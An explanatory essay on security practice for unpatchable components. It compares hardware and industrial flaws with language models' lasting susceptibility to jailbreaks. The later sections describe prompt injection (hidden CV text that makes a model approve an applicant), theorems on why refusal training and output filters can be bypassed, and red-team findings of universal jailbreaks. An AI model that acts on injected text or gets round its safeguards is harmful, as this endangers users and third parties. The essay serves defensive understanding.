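# Security practice for components that cannot be patched, applied to language models

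## Patching, and what happens when it is impossible

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to make a system do something its owner does not want. The usual remedy is a patch, a change to the component that removes the flaw. Some flaws are never patched. The faulty code may be in a chip that nobody can rewrite, or in an industrial controller whose maker stopped supporting it years ago. Owners often keep running these components because replacing them would cost too much or require stopping the plant. Security engineers have long handled such cases by putting other protections around the component, limiting what can reach it, monitoring it, and deciding whether they can accept the remaining risk.

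Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now candidates for the same treatment. Developers have trained them for years to refuse dangerous requests, but people still find ways around the refusals. People disagree about whether this weakness is permanent, but organisations are running models that have it today, so they are in roughly the same position as the owner of the old controller.

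### From discovery to patch

Normally, someone finds a flaw and reports it, someone else rates how serious it is, the vendor writes a patch, and the owners of the affected machines install it.

The finder of a flaw may be the vendor's own tester, an outside researcher, a criminal who won't report it, or, increasingly, an AI system. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) dates the change to April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview, and reports that AI has since been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives two mid-November counts of the flaws published that year, 100,222 from the security firm VulnCheck and 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws, a share that VulnCheck finds steady. At that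 rate, there would be perhaps 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, up from fewer than 700 in 2025. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that AI is changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

Reporting a flaw means getting it a number in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone can be sure they are talking about the same flaw. CERT/CC's *What is CVE?* explains that large vendors such as Microsoft and Red Hat number the flaws in their own products. If a supplier lacks that authority, MITRE, an American non-profit, assigns the number as a last resort. MITRE prefers the supplier to ask, but will take a request from the discoverer if the supplier refuses or does not answer. Discoverers sometimes get the number first and pass it to the supplier before telling the public.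 Telling the supplier first matters because publication usually raises the risk by showing attackers where to look.

The next step is a severity score, which helps owners decide what to fix first. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, used to add its own score and other details to every entry in the catalogue. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST fell behind even though it processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Since April 2026 it has given priority to the flaws it considers most dangerous and listed the others without immediate analysis. It also no longer routinely adds its own score when the body that submitted a flaw has already scored it.

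*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for NIST, describes the owner's part in patching. The owner decides how urgent the patch is, schedules it, obtains it, confirms that it is genuine, tests it, installs it and checks that it took effect. The owner then keeps checking, since someone may uninstall the patch or restore an old version from a backup. The guide recommends starting with a small group of machines, so that a bad patch breaks only those. Careful testing makes a bad patch easier to catch but gives attackers more time before the patch is installed. In one week of November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, and Hendrix and Faler take them as a sign that the rush to patch is itself breaking things. The timing is only suggestive, but it fits the trade-off.

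### When the patch is missing

According to Souppaya and Scarfone, patching, updating and upgrading are the only remedies that can completely eliminate a vulnerability without removing functionality from the software.

Often the patch is only delayed. The vendor may need weeks or months to write it, or the owner may have to wait for a maintenance window or for a regulator to certify the new version. In other cases the patch will never come, because the vendor has ended support or the device cannot take updates. *CVE Records States and Tags*, a podcast episode from the CVE Program, discusses a tag the catalogue uses for products that were already out of support when their flaw got its number.

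People use "unpatchable" loosely. Souppaya and Scarfone apply it even to machines that have a patch available but cannot be taken offline long enough to install it. In the stricter sense, a component is unpatchable if it has a known flaw that nobody can remove while it stays in service. An emergency measure that covers a two-week gap can be crude, since the owner will remove it when the patch arrives, but one that covers an unpatchable flaw has to hold for as long as the component runs, against attackers who have just as long to study it.

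An owner who cannot patch a component still has several options. Consider a hospital scanner whose built-in computer runs an operating system that the vendor no longer supports. The hospital can make an attack less likely, for instance with a firewall that lets only two named workstations communicate with the scanner. It can make a successful attack less harmful by keeping patient records off the machine and off the part of the network an intruder would reach first. It can also accept the risk and keep using the scanner, or replace it. Firewalls and network separation used this way are compensating controls, measures that stand in for the normal remedy and should give comparable protection. The risk that remains once all the controls are in place is the residual risk.

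Souppaya and Scarfone divide the possible responses to a risk a little differently, into accepting, mitigating, transferring and avoiding it. Mitigating covers patching and every other control, so when patching is impossible it helps to split the remaining controls into those that make an attack less likely and those that reduce the damage. Avoiding means retiring the component or switching off the vulnerable function. Transferring means sharing the consequences with someone else, through insurance or by moving to an online service whose provider does the patching. Insurance pays the owner for part of the loss but leaves the flaw just as exploitable, so it is not much use if the people hurt are outsiders.

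Acceptance is also the default, because an organisation that runs software accepts the risk of its flaws, known and unknown, even if nobody has decided to. The guide's advice on unpatchable equipment is therefore mostly about making the organisation decide. It recommends that security engineers review a set of long-term protections in advance and use more than one of them. It also recommends that the organisation periodically check whether the protections still work and whether the equipment is still worth the cost of protecting it.

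Official advice differs somewhat on how long such an arrangement may last. One of the sample equipment groups in Souppaya and Scarfone consists of old industrial systems that can no longer be patched and would cause serious harm if compromised. The listed protections are network isolation and physical security. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a stricter view. Its technology chief, Whitehouse, said in remarks quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"* that organisations will need to replace technology that can no longer receive updates, or bring it back into support, especially where outsiders can reach it. On that view, compensating controls are a temporary measure until this is done.

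### A controller, a chip and a language model

Engineers class industrial equipment as operational technology, which *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) defines as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. A typical example is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and follows a stored program to switch pumps, valves or motors, often for decades. A boot ROM is the first code a chip runs when the power comes on. The manufacturer fixes this code in the silicon when making the chip, so a mistake in it lasts as long as the chip.

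A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It adds the token to the text and predicts again, building its answer one token at a time. The predictions depend on a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters. In a stage called pre-training, an automatic process, not an engineer, adjusts these numbers over a vast body of text until the predictions are good.

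After pre-training, a model has no particular habit of refusing requests. Developers add one by fine-tuning, a further and shorter round of training. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this, in which developers show the model requests it should refuse, paired with suitable replies, and adjust its parameters until it responds similarly. The result is a learned tendency, so there is no line of code to correct when a refusal fails. The paper also points out that a model can act on many more inputs than fine-tuning can cover, and compares the procedure to adding security to the internet after it was built.

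Many developers therefore place classifiers around the model. These are separate automated systems that judge the model's inputs or outputs and can block them. If the model answers a request it was trained to refuse, a classifier may still block the answer before the user sees it. Part of the appeal of classifiers is that the developer can change them without changing the model. A model's safeguards consist of refusal training, classifiers, rules about who gets access, and monitoring.

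When someone finds a new way past the safeguards, developers respond much as software vendors do. They train against it or block it, then wait for the next one. Williams-King and colleagues call these fixes "bandaids" because each targets one method of attack while many similar ones may remain. They also think attackers have the easier task, since a new attack is just a new piece of text, while a new defence takes research and training. If they are right, much of what this field calls patching blocks known ways of exploiting a flaw without removing it.

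### Who the attacker is

Jailbreaks and prompt injection are two kinds of attack on language models that are easy to confuse. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes input that gets the model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The model then follows those instructions against the interest of its user, who is usually a victim.

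Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help making a nerve agent. The model refuses, and the person tries other inputs until one produces a usable answer. This is a jailbreak, and the harm lies in the text itself, which nobody can take back once the person has read it. Nobody has broken into a system, and the operator would not notice any malfunction from the outside.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, gives an example of prompt injection in which a recruiter uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides text in a CV, invisible to human readers, that tells the model to approve the application, and the model does. The text is harmless to read, but it gets the wrong person an interview. In an assistant that can read and send email, the same weakness could leak private correspondence to a stranger. David C says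 the problem arises because developers join their own instructions and outside content into one stretch of text, and the model has no built-in way to tell which part is which. If the model can operate other software, the worst case is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to that software.

Sources differ on where prompt injection ends and jailbreaking begins. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, depend on how the attack works. Prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, while jailbreaking subverts the safety filters built into the model. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, in the summary published by the OECD, lists direct and indirect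 prompt injection, with "misuse violations" as a separate entry. "Direct" injection generally means that the user types the overriding instructions. If attacks are classified by who the attacker is, a user who does this to get forbidden help is jailbreaking.

The kind of attacker does not strictly determine the kind of harm. A user can jailbreak a model that operates software and have it attack somebody else's computers, which causes harm through actions. But the typical cases still differ, and the difference affects what the owner can do. If harm comes through actions or leaks, the owner can reduce the damage by giving the model less to act on and fewer secrets to leak, much as the hospital did with its scanner. These restrictions don't help when the answer itself is the harm, because a chatbot with no network connection or file access can still explain how to make a weapon.

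David C already treats prompt injection as a residual risk whose likelihood or impact can at best be reduced, and says a language model may be the wrong tool where a system's security cannot tolerate the risk that remains. These are the same options the hospital has, except for the patch. But controls built for flawed machines may not work as well for a flawed model. The scanner's firewall works because the hospital knows which two workstations need to connect to it. A public chatbot accepts almost any text from almost anyone, and its attacker may be a customer with a valid account.

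## Which flaws are permanent in machines and chips

A flaw is unpatchable in the strict sense if nobody can remove it while the component stays in service. Owners can easily mistake other flaws for this kind. An unpatched flaw has a fix that the owner has not installed. gHale (2026), in *Rockwell Updates Logix Platform*, describes a typical one in the Logix controllers of Rockwell Automation, an American maker of industrial equipment. A faulty message could stop a controller until someone switched the power off and on again. Rockwell released an update, so a controller is exposed only until its owner installs it. A newly found flaw may get a patch later, and the vendor of an unsupported product could often still write one. A supported product can also have an unpatchable flaw. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026) points out that the affected chips still run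 Apple's latest operating system.

Permanent flaws can be grouped by what prevents patching. The faulty code may be part of the silicon, the flaw may be a side effect of how the hardware works, or the design may lack a check on who is sending commands. Sometimes a patch exists but the owner cannot install it.

### Code fixed in silicon

The boot ROM in an iPhone checks that the next software to load comes from Apple, and all later checks depend on this one. In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) for the boot ROM in Apple's A5 to A11 chips, which were used in every iPhone from the 4S to the X. Anyone who used it could run their own code on the phone before Apple's checks took effect.

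Hatleback, Dormann and Manion explain in their CERT/CC note on the flaw that an attacker must have the phone in hand, connect it to a computer and start it in a special recovery mode called DFU. Restarting the phone undoes the attacker's changes. Without the PIN or fingerprint, the attacker also cannot read what is protected by the Secure Enclave, a separate processor inside Apple's chips that guards the encryption keys. According to the note, only replacing the device guarantees immunity.

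The security firm Trail of Bits gave much the same advice on the day of publication. Its *Tethered jailbreaks are back* urged journalists, activists and politicians to buy a phone with an A12 chip or newer, and told everyone to use a long passcode with letters in it. Apple was still selling the iPhone 8, which had the flaw. Correcting it would have meant changing the chip's design, and Trail of Bits thought this unlikely because Apple had not done so for the iPhone 4 after a similar discovery in 2010. The exposure therefore ended gradually, as owners paid for new phones.

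The recommended phones also have a boot ROM flaw. In June 2026 the research company Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an exploit that works on the A12, the A13 and two Apple Watch chips. Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) reports that the flaw cannot be exploited on the A14 and later chips, and again recommends newer hardware as the most effective remedy. An attacker needs the phone itself, DFU mode and a small extra circuit board, since an ordinary computer cannot run the exploit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*. These requirements limit broad abuse but do little to protect a seized or stolen phone. A month later Elcomsoft, which sells tools for extracting data from phones, was adding the exploit to its product, according to its *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026).

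One protection was in place before anyone published the flaw. Apple's *Protecting keys in alternate boot modes* explains that on A12 devices the Secure Enclave locks access to passcode-protected data once the main processor enters DFU mode. Paradigm Shift agrees that usbliter8 does not directly compromise the Secure Enclave, but warns that control of the boot process can make further attacks possible.

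### Side effects of how the hardware works

Modern processors save time by guessing which branch a program will take and running it before they can know whether the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the work, but *dfence* (2026) explains that the discarded work leaves traces from which an attacker can learn secrets. Researchers disclosed this flaw in January 2018 under the name Spectre. An attacker usually has to get some code running on the victim's machine first, which is not very hard on a cloud server that several customers share, or in a browser that runs code from every page it opens.

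The crudest workaround, which Intel and AMD proposed for the first variant of Spectre, is to stop the processor from guessing at risky points. According to *PerSpectron* (2026), this eliminates the speed that guessing was meant to gain there. Some defences slow the processor less, but the paper finds that several known ones either slow the system heavily or stop only one variant. *EVAX* (2026) notes that Spectre still works on a processor that stops ordinary programs from using its guesses to reach the operating system's memory, so blocking one route is not enough. Nothing has ended the exposure as a whole, because a processor that never guessed would be far slower. Eight years after the disclosure of Spectre, *dfence* proposes a new, more selective barrier.

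Rowhammer is a flaw in memory chips, which store each bit as a tiny electric charge in rows of cells that manufacturers have packed ever closer together. If a program activates one row often enough, it can flip bits in neighbouring rows, including rows it has no right to change. *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026) reports that flipping a bit took about 140,000 activations in 2014 and about 4,800 in 2020, although the two figures come from slightly different measures. In DDR5, the current generation of memory, the number has stayed between 5,000 and 12,000.

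Here too the attacker needs to run a program on the machine. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated an attack on DDR5 memory, which people had thought more resistant. SecurityWeek reports that in the demonstration an ordinary program gained higher privileges on a standard PC in as little as 109 seconds.

Chip makers' main workaround has been a small tracker inside the memory, which notices heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours before the charge drifts too far. *Loaded Dice* (2026) puts the usual size of these trackers at 4 to 28 entries for each bank of memory, and reports that researchers have got past them on both DDR4 and DDR5. Stronger remedies cost speed:

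- Tripling how often the memory refreshes itself stopped Phoenix and slowed the system by 8.4%, according to SecurityWeek.
- Counting the activations of every row is a more principled solution. Taneja and Qureshi put the slowdown at about 8.4% as well, which is a coincidence, since this is a different measurement of a different remedy.
- *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) shows that row counting creates a new leak, because the time a memory access takes can reveal secrets such as encryption keys. Closing that leak costs another 3.4%.

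Microsoft's Azure Cobalt 200 processor uses a cheaper defence called Sigries, which sits outside the memory chips. It keeps a short list of busy rows and switches to random refreshes when the list overflows. Taneja and Qureshi found a gap at the moment it switches back. The gap comes from combining two methods that are each safe alone. They calculated that an attacker who used several parts of the memory in turn could cause a failure in about one second, compared with 13 years for a design that always refreshes at random. The exact figure is uncertain because Microsoft has not published the settings, so the researchers had to estimate them.

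The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) notes that memory already in use cannot be updated. Cloud companies have begun to reuse memory modules from retired servers, so Taneja and Qureshi expect that vulnerable DDR5 may stay in service for more than a decade. Intel's *Rowhammer* states more generally that "security assumptions have a finite lifespan".

### Designs that do not check who is giving orders

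Modbus is a protocol for messages between industrial devices, which Modicon introduced in 1979 for its programmable logic controllers (PLCs). A Modbus message contains a device number, an instruction and some data, but nothing that proves who sent it. If a PLC receives a well-formed command to open a valve, it opens the valve. The PLC is doing what the protocol requires, so there is no faulty code to correct. If a vendor added a check on the sender to one device, that device could not communicate with the rest of the plant.

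An attacker therefore needs only a network path to the device. The usual workaround is a separate network and a firewall, as with the hospital scanner. This requires extra equipment and upkeep and makes remote maintenance harder, and some owners skip it. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, has seen a significant increase in attackers targeting PLCs at waterworks and has asked operators to take exposed ones off the internet, according to Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT*. In 2018 the organisation that maintains Modbus published a version in which devices prove their identity to each other. It helps only where both devices support it, so most plants remain exposed until they replace old equipment.

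Rockwell's Logix controllers do check that engineering software is genuine Rockwell software, but the check depends on a shared secret cryptographic key. Three groups of researchers independently discovered that an outsider could obtain the key. An attacker who has it and can reach a controller over the network could change the program that runs the machinery. Rockwell Automation's *CVE-2021-22681* (2021) rates the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and concludes that it "cannot be mitigated with a patch". The advisory does not give the reason, but a new key would presumably have cut existing software off from existing controllers.

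For nearly every model, the first workaround Rockwell lists is a physical switch on the controller. In the "Run" position, it can block unauthorised changes to the program, but it also blocks authorised ones, so an engineer may have to walk to the machine before making a change. Rockwell's other main remedy is CIP Security, which makes both ends of a connection prove their identity cryptographically. Some newer controllers have it built in. Others need an additional communication module or a separate box in front of the controller, available since May 2021. Rockwell has no specific workaround for one product, SoftLogix 5800, and refers customers to its general guide on network design.

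Five years passed between the disclosure and the first confirmed attacks. 1898 & Co.'s *Rockwell Automation Logix products actively exploited authentication bypass* reports that Rockwell confirmed exploitation in March 2026. CISA then gave American federal agencies three weeks to deal with the flaw, and CIRCL's *CVE-2021-22681 (GCVE-0-2021-22681)* lists the deadline as 26 March. The flaw was as usable in 2025 as on the day it was disclosed, though an owner who had seen no attacks by then might reasonably have relaxed. Rockwell still lists it as not corrected.

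### Patches the owner cannot install

The faulty-message flaw that gHale describes has a patch, but installing it can be delayed because updating a controller generally means stopping whatever it controls. A chemical plant that runs day and night may have to wait for its yearly shutdown. An attacker must be able to send messages to the controller to use the flaw, so until the shutdown the plant can only restrict which machines may send them. It has to maintain those restrictions until it installs the patch during the shutdown, which ends the exposure.

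Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025), in *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, add that a plant may need the equipment vendor to approve the new version first. Waiting won't help if the vendor has gone out of business or dropped the product, as Adobe did with Flash Player. The plant can then end the exposure only by replacing or removing the product.

Owners in this position get little help from vendors. Huff and colleagues had eight analysts review CISA's catalogue of nearly 1,400 flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. They estimated that about 65% could plausibly occur in industrial settings. Only 13.4% of all the entries came with a specific alternative to patching, and another 5% came with advice too general to act on. The team then devised 252 alternative measures covering 198 flaws, and the most common was separating networks. The analysts judged how well these measures would work from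 descriptions of the attacks, and the measures have yet to be tested on real equipment.

Whether a flaw of this kind is permanent depends on when the owner can stop the machines to patch it. A factory that closes at weekends can patch it then, but one that runs continuously cannot patch it for most of the year.

### When later software limits the damage

Apple could not change the boot ROM in phones it had already sold, but it could change what an attacker could get with checkm8. Katalov's *iOS 16* (2022) describes two rounds of changes. Katalov runs the forensic company Elcomsoft, whose customers use checkm8 to extract data from phones, so he had a commercial interest in what it could still do. With iOS 14, a checkm8 user could not extract data from phones with the A10 and A11 chips while a passcode was set, but could do so once the passcode was removed. Researchers then found a flaw in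 the A10's Secure Enclave that made the data on those phones accessible even with a passcode set. Nobody had found a similar flaw in the A11. With iOS 16, an A11 phone stayed locked if its owner had ever used a passcode.

Elcomsoft concluded that these phones had become "practically invulnerable" and that software could fix the flaw, contrary to what had been claimed. When checkm8 came out, a reader of Schneier's *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* (2019) had similarly argued that the flaw would be as good as fixed if Apple could force attackers to take the chip out of the phone.

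By the definition used here, Apple has not patched the flaw, because the boot ROM still contains the mistake and anyone holding the phone can still run their own code at start-up. The claim is nearly right for an owner worried about a thief reading their messages, since the Secure Enclave withholds the keys to their data. But that protection fails if someone breaks the Secure Enclave too, as happened with the A10. Elcomsoft made the same reservation, adding that its conclusion held only until someone found such a flaw in the A11. Phones still on iOS 15.7 or earlier also lack the protection. Elcomsoft's later article, *The Implications of Resetting the Screen Lock Passcode in iOS Forensics*, states more carefully that Apple cannot change the boot code but has largely mitigated the effects on data extraction.

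So a flaw can be permanent even when one particular harm from it is prevented. A useful test is whether the protection would still work if everything around the flawed component failed. A real patch passes this test, but Apple's changes don't. Rockwell's separate security box also fails, because the controller behind it will still accept the old key if someone unplugs the box. CIP Security built into the controller itself is harder to classify. Rockwell says in its advisory that this feature "remediates" the flaw when properly deployed, and also that no patch can. Both can be true if the feature is a setting that the owner has to turn on and keep on.

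### Five conditions for living with a permanent flaw

Engineers have kept all these components in service, though some with more difficulty than others. Comparing the cases suggests five conditions that make this possible. No standard lists them together, but they offer a way to judge whether the same methods would suit a different kind of component, such as a language model.

1. Engineers can describe the flaw exactly, so they know which devices have it and can test whether a control works.
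2. They know what an attacker needs first, which tells them where to put the control.
3. The component has a narrow range of legitimate behaviour, so a filter can block everything else.
4. The component does not act on its own. It does what its program or its user tells it, and the owner only has to guard against outsiders.
5. A replacement without the flaw exists or can be built, so the arrangement has an end.

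The table shows how far each case meets them. It leaves out flaws whose patches owners cannot install, because those flaws are too varied to judge together.

| Flaw | Can be described | Preconditions known | Narrow behaviour | Does not act on its own | Replacement removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple boot ROM flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spectre | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
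| Rowhammer | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Modbus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Rockwell key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Researchers understand the causes of Spectre and Rowhammer very well, but they cannot list in advance every way of exploiting them, so defences that worked against known attacks kept failing against new ones. A processor also has no narrow range of proper behaviour, because it has to run whatever program it is given. Memory is slightly easier to defend, because ordinary programs rarely activate one row thousands of times within the 32 milliseconds between refreshes. The defence Taneja and Qureshi propose uses this difference and acts only when activity passes a threshold. So a component that accepts almost any input can still be defended if attacks differ from normal use in some way that a simple counter can measure.

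PLCs meet the fourth condition only in part. They open valves and start motors without human approval, but they follow a stored program that an engineer can read and check. They don't try other methods when one is blocked, so a firewall that stops a PLC from sending a certain message will keep stopping it.

Replacing hardware does not always remove the problem. Someone who bought an A12 phone in 2019 avoided checkm8 but got usbliter8, which was not yet publicly known. Newer processors still use speculative execution, and newer memory still flips bits, though less readily. Rockwell's list of affected controllers includes the ControlLogix 5590, which has CIP Security built in. A plant that buys one has a better way to protect itself from the old flaw, but still has to set it up.

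## Whether susceptibility to jailbreaks is a permanent flaw

A boot ROM flaw is permanent because nobody can rewrite the silicon. A language model has no such physical obstacle, since its developer can retrain it at any time. Anyone who calls its susceptibility to jailbreaks permanent is therefore making a claim about what retraining can achieve. The argument has three premises:

1. A model enforces no boundary between instructions and other text, and its refusals follow a boundary learned from examples, which is only approximately right.
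2. Further training moves the learned boundary without making it exact.
3. Skilled testers keep finding ways across it, even on well-defended models.

If all three premises hold, the flaw will probably persist. This is not a proof, because the third premise only describes what has happened so far, and the next model could be different. Three groups of researchers have proved that some part of the problem is insoluble, but under assumptions that real models may not meet.

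### The missing boundary

The NCSC's case starts with SQL injection, a flaw that engineers did manage to fix. In an SQL injection attack, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare. David C explains that the proper fix is the parameterised query, which tells the database in advance which part of a message is the command, so that whatever the visitor types can only be data.

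This works because a database already handles commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train it to prioritize their instructions, or they can mark outside content as data. Both methods make attacks harder, but neither gives the model a built-in separation between instructions and data.

David C therefore prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". David C's forecast is more cautious, with only "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

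Only part of this analysis of prompt injection applies to jailbreaks, where the text comes from a user whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. Suppose a model had a perfect boundary, so that the developer's rules always outranked the user's words and nothing in a document counted as an instruction. The job applicant's hidden text would have no effect, and a user could no longer persuade the model to ignore its rule against helping with nerve agents. But the model would still have to recognise which requests fall under that rule, and it would answer any that it failed to recognise. The NCSC's diagnosis therefore explains why a user can override a model's rules, but not why a model misjudges a request.

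A language model misjudges some requests because it learns from examples where the boundary lies between those it should refuse and those it should answer. The learned boundary roughly fits the examples, but between them it can lie some way from the one the developer would have drawn. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats this as a general feature of machine learning. Better data makes the boundary more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly, so the boundary remains exploitable.

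Developers can widen the boundary of what they block to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Anthropic did this on a large scale with the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the added area a "safety margin" and acknowledges that it frustrates legitimate users. The margin makes attacks harder, but the new boundary is as approximate as the old one.

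### Behaviours that training only makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the second premise into a theorem. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. Before anyone types anything, the ill-behaved source has some small weight, α, and training against bad behaviour makes α smaller. A prompt changes the weights, because the model continues in the manner of whichever source better fits the text so far. The theorem states that, as long as α is above zero, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as its ill-behaved part. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

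(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here β measures how strongly a typical sentence from the ill-behaved source indicates its origin, and ε is how close the model must get to that source's level of bad behaviour. The logarithm matters most. Each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the ill-behaved source, so an attacker can offset even an enormous reduction in α with only a little more text.

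For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 and log 1/α at between 18 and 30, which means a starting weight between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. If ε is 0.1, the formula gives prompts of about one to seven sentences. Training that made the behaviour another million times rarer would add 0.7 to 2.8 sentences. Having the model write a thousand answers and keeping only the best-behaved one would add at most 1.4 sentences.

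Wolf and colleagues also tested this on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Nobody knows how to extract a model's ill-behaved part, so they trained a second copy to behave badly and used that as a stand-in. From the measured values, they predicted that the chat model would start behaving badly after about three sentences, which is roughly when it did. In a model without safety training, β was one-fifth as large. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour both rarer and easier to single out.

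The theorem assumes that the model splits into two parts that stay distinct, and that the bad part stays bad whatever the prompt. The experiments fit this convenient assumption but do not establish it. The theorem also assumes that the parameters stay fixed, and it does not account for any classifier placed around the model. The experiments tested attitudes, such as agreeableness, and a model that has become willing to describe a weapon may still describe it wrongly. The result does not apply if α is exactly zero. A prompt cannot elicit instructions for making a nerve agent from a model that never learned how to make one, but nobody has shown that ordinary refusal training can reduce α to zero.

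### What a filter cannot tell apart

If the model's own refusals are unreliable, a filter might catch what gets through. Two papers set limits on that hope.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters that judge text by its meaning. Its first argument uses Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious. Because models write programs, no filter can reliably sort all their output into safe and unsafe. The paper acknowledges that the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but cites virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard on real machines too. That example also supports a more hopeful view, since companies have run virus scanners for decades without expecting them to catch everything.

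Glukhov and colleagues' second argument holds for texts of limited length. Suppose a user and a model share a code that the filter does not know. Any harmless-looking answer could then be a forbidden one in disguise. If a disguised text counts as equally forbidden, the filter has to block everything or allow everything. The proof assumes that the model can apply whatever code the user specifies, and Glukhov and colleagues point out that models of the time often made mistakes at such tasks. It also assumes that the filter must stop forbidden texts with certainty. It does not rule out a filter that blocks any answer it cannot read, though such a filter would annoy some honest users.

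Neither argument applies to filters that check only for forbidden patterns and ignore meaning, but a third one does. A user can ask for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful, and no filter that checks one answer at a time can detect this. Restricting the model to a list of approved answers would prevent much of this, but it would also remove most of the reason for having a language model. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the matter as a security problem, by controlling access and monitoring users, and stop looking for a filter that solves it.

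*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) bases its main theorem on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that hides a message so that anyone can recover it, but only after a set amount of computing. A model has time to solve such a puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster than the model does not, so the filter cannot distinguish some harmful prompts from innocent ones. The theorem assumes that the puzzles are as slow to solve as cryptographers think. It also assumes that the filter is weaker than the model, which is realistic because a filter of equal power would need about as much computing as the model, and somebody would then have to make sure the filter itself behaved well.

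The theorem proves that filtering fails for at least one model. Ball and colleagues built that model for the proof and accept that its behavior may be contrived. Two further theorems cover filters with far more computing time, but they require a model that uses cryptographic keys to cooperate with the attacker. In reply to the objection that such constructions are artificial, Ball and colleagues mention a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a weakness that people had once considered purely theoretical.

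A separate theorem about filters on a model's answers holds even for filters that run longer than the model. Its proof constructs both the model and the standard of harm. The paper acknowledges that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, and gives a subtly discriminatory business plan as an example of harm that is harder to recognise. Instructions for a known nerve agent are easier to identify as harmful, at least for a filter with expert knowledge, so this theorem is less relevant to the misuse that worries developers most.

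Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter outside a model's internals can make it safe, but their proofs show only that no such filter works for every possible model. The result does not cover filters that read the internals, such as the automated probe described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which screens the model's internal activity for signs of hacking. Still, filters less capable than the model they protect do cause problems in practice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands messages that the system monitoring it does not.

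The three papers rule out certain kinds of guarantee, but none proves that a commercial model with its safeguards must have a jailbreak that someone can find. Testing is needed to determine whether people can bypass those safeguards in practice.

### The hours it took

AISI tests safeguards by posing as an attacker, usually in cooperation with the developer. By the time of its trends report, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests. According to AISI, the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

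The effort needed to jailbreak a model varied a great deal. AISI compares two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological weapons and other biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the second, whose safeguards were clearly better. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, while those for other harmful requests took only 10 minutes.

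AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much work a developer has put into its defences. It found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, with ability accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance. Developers therefore cannot expect the problem to go away as models become more capable.

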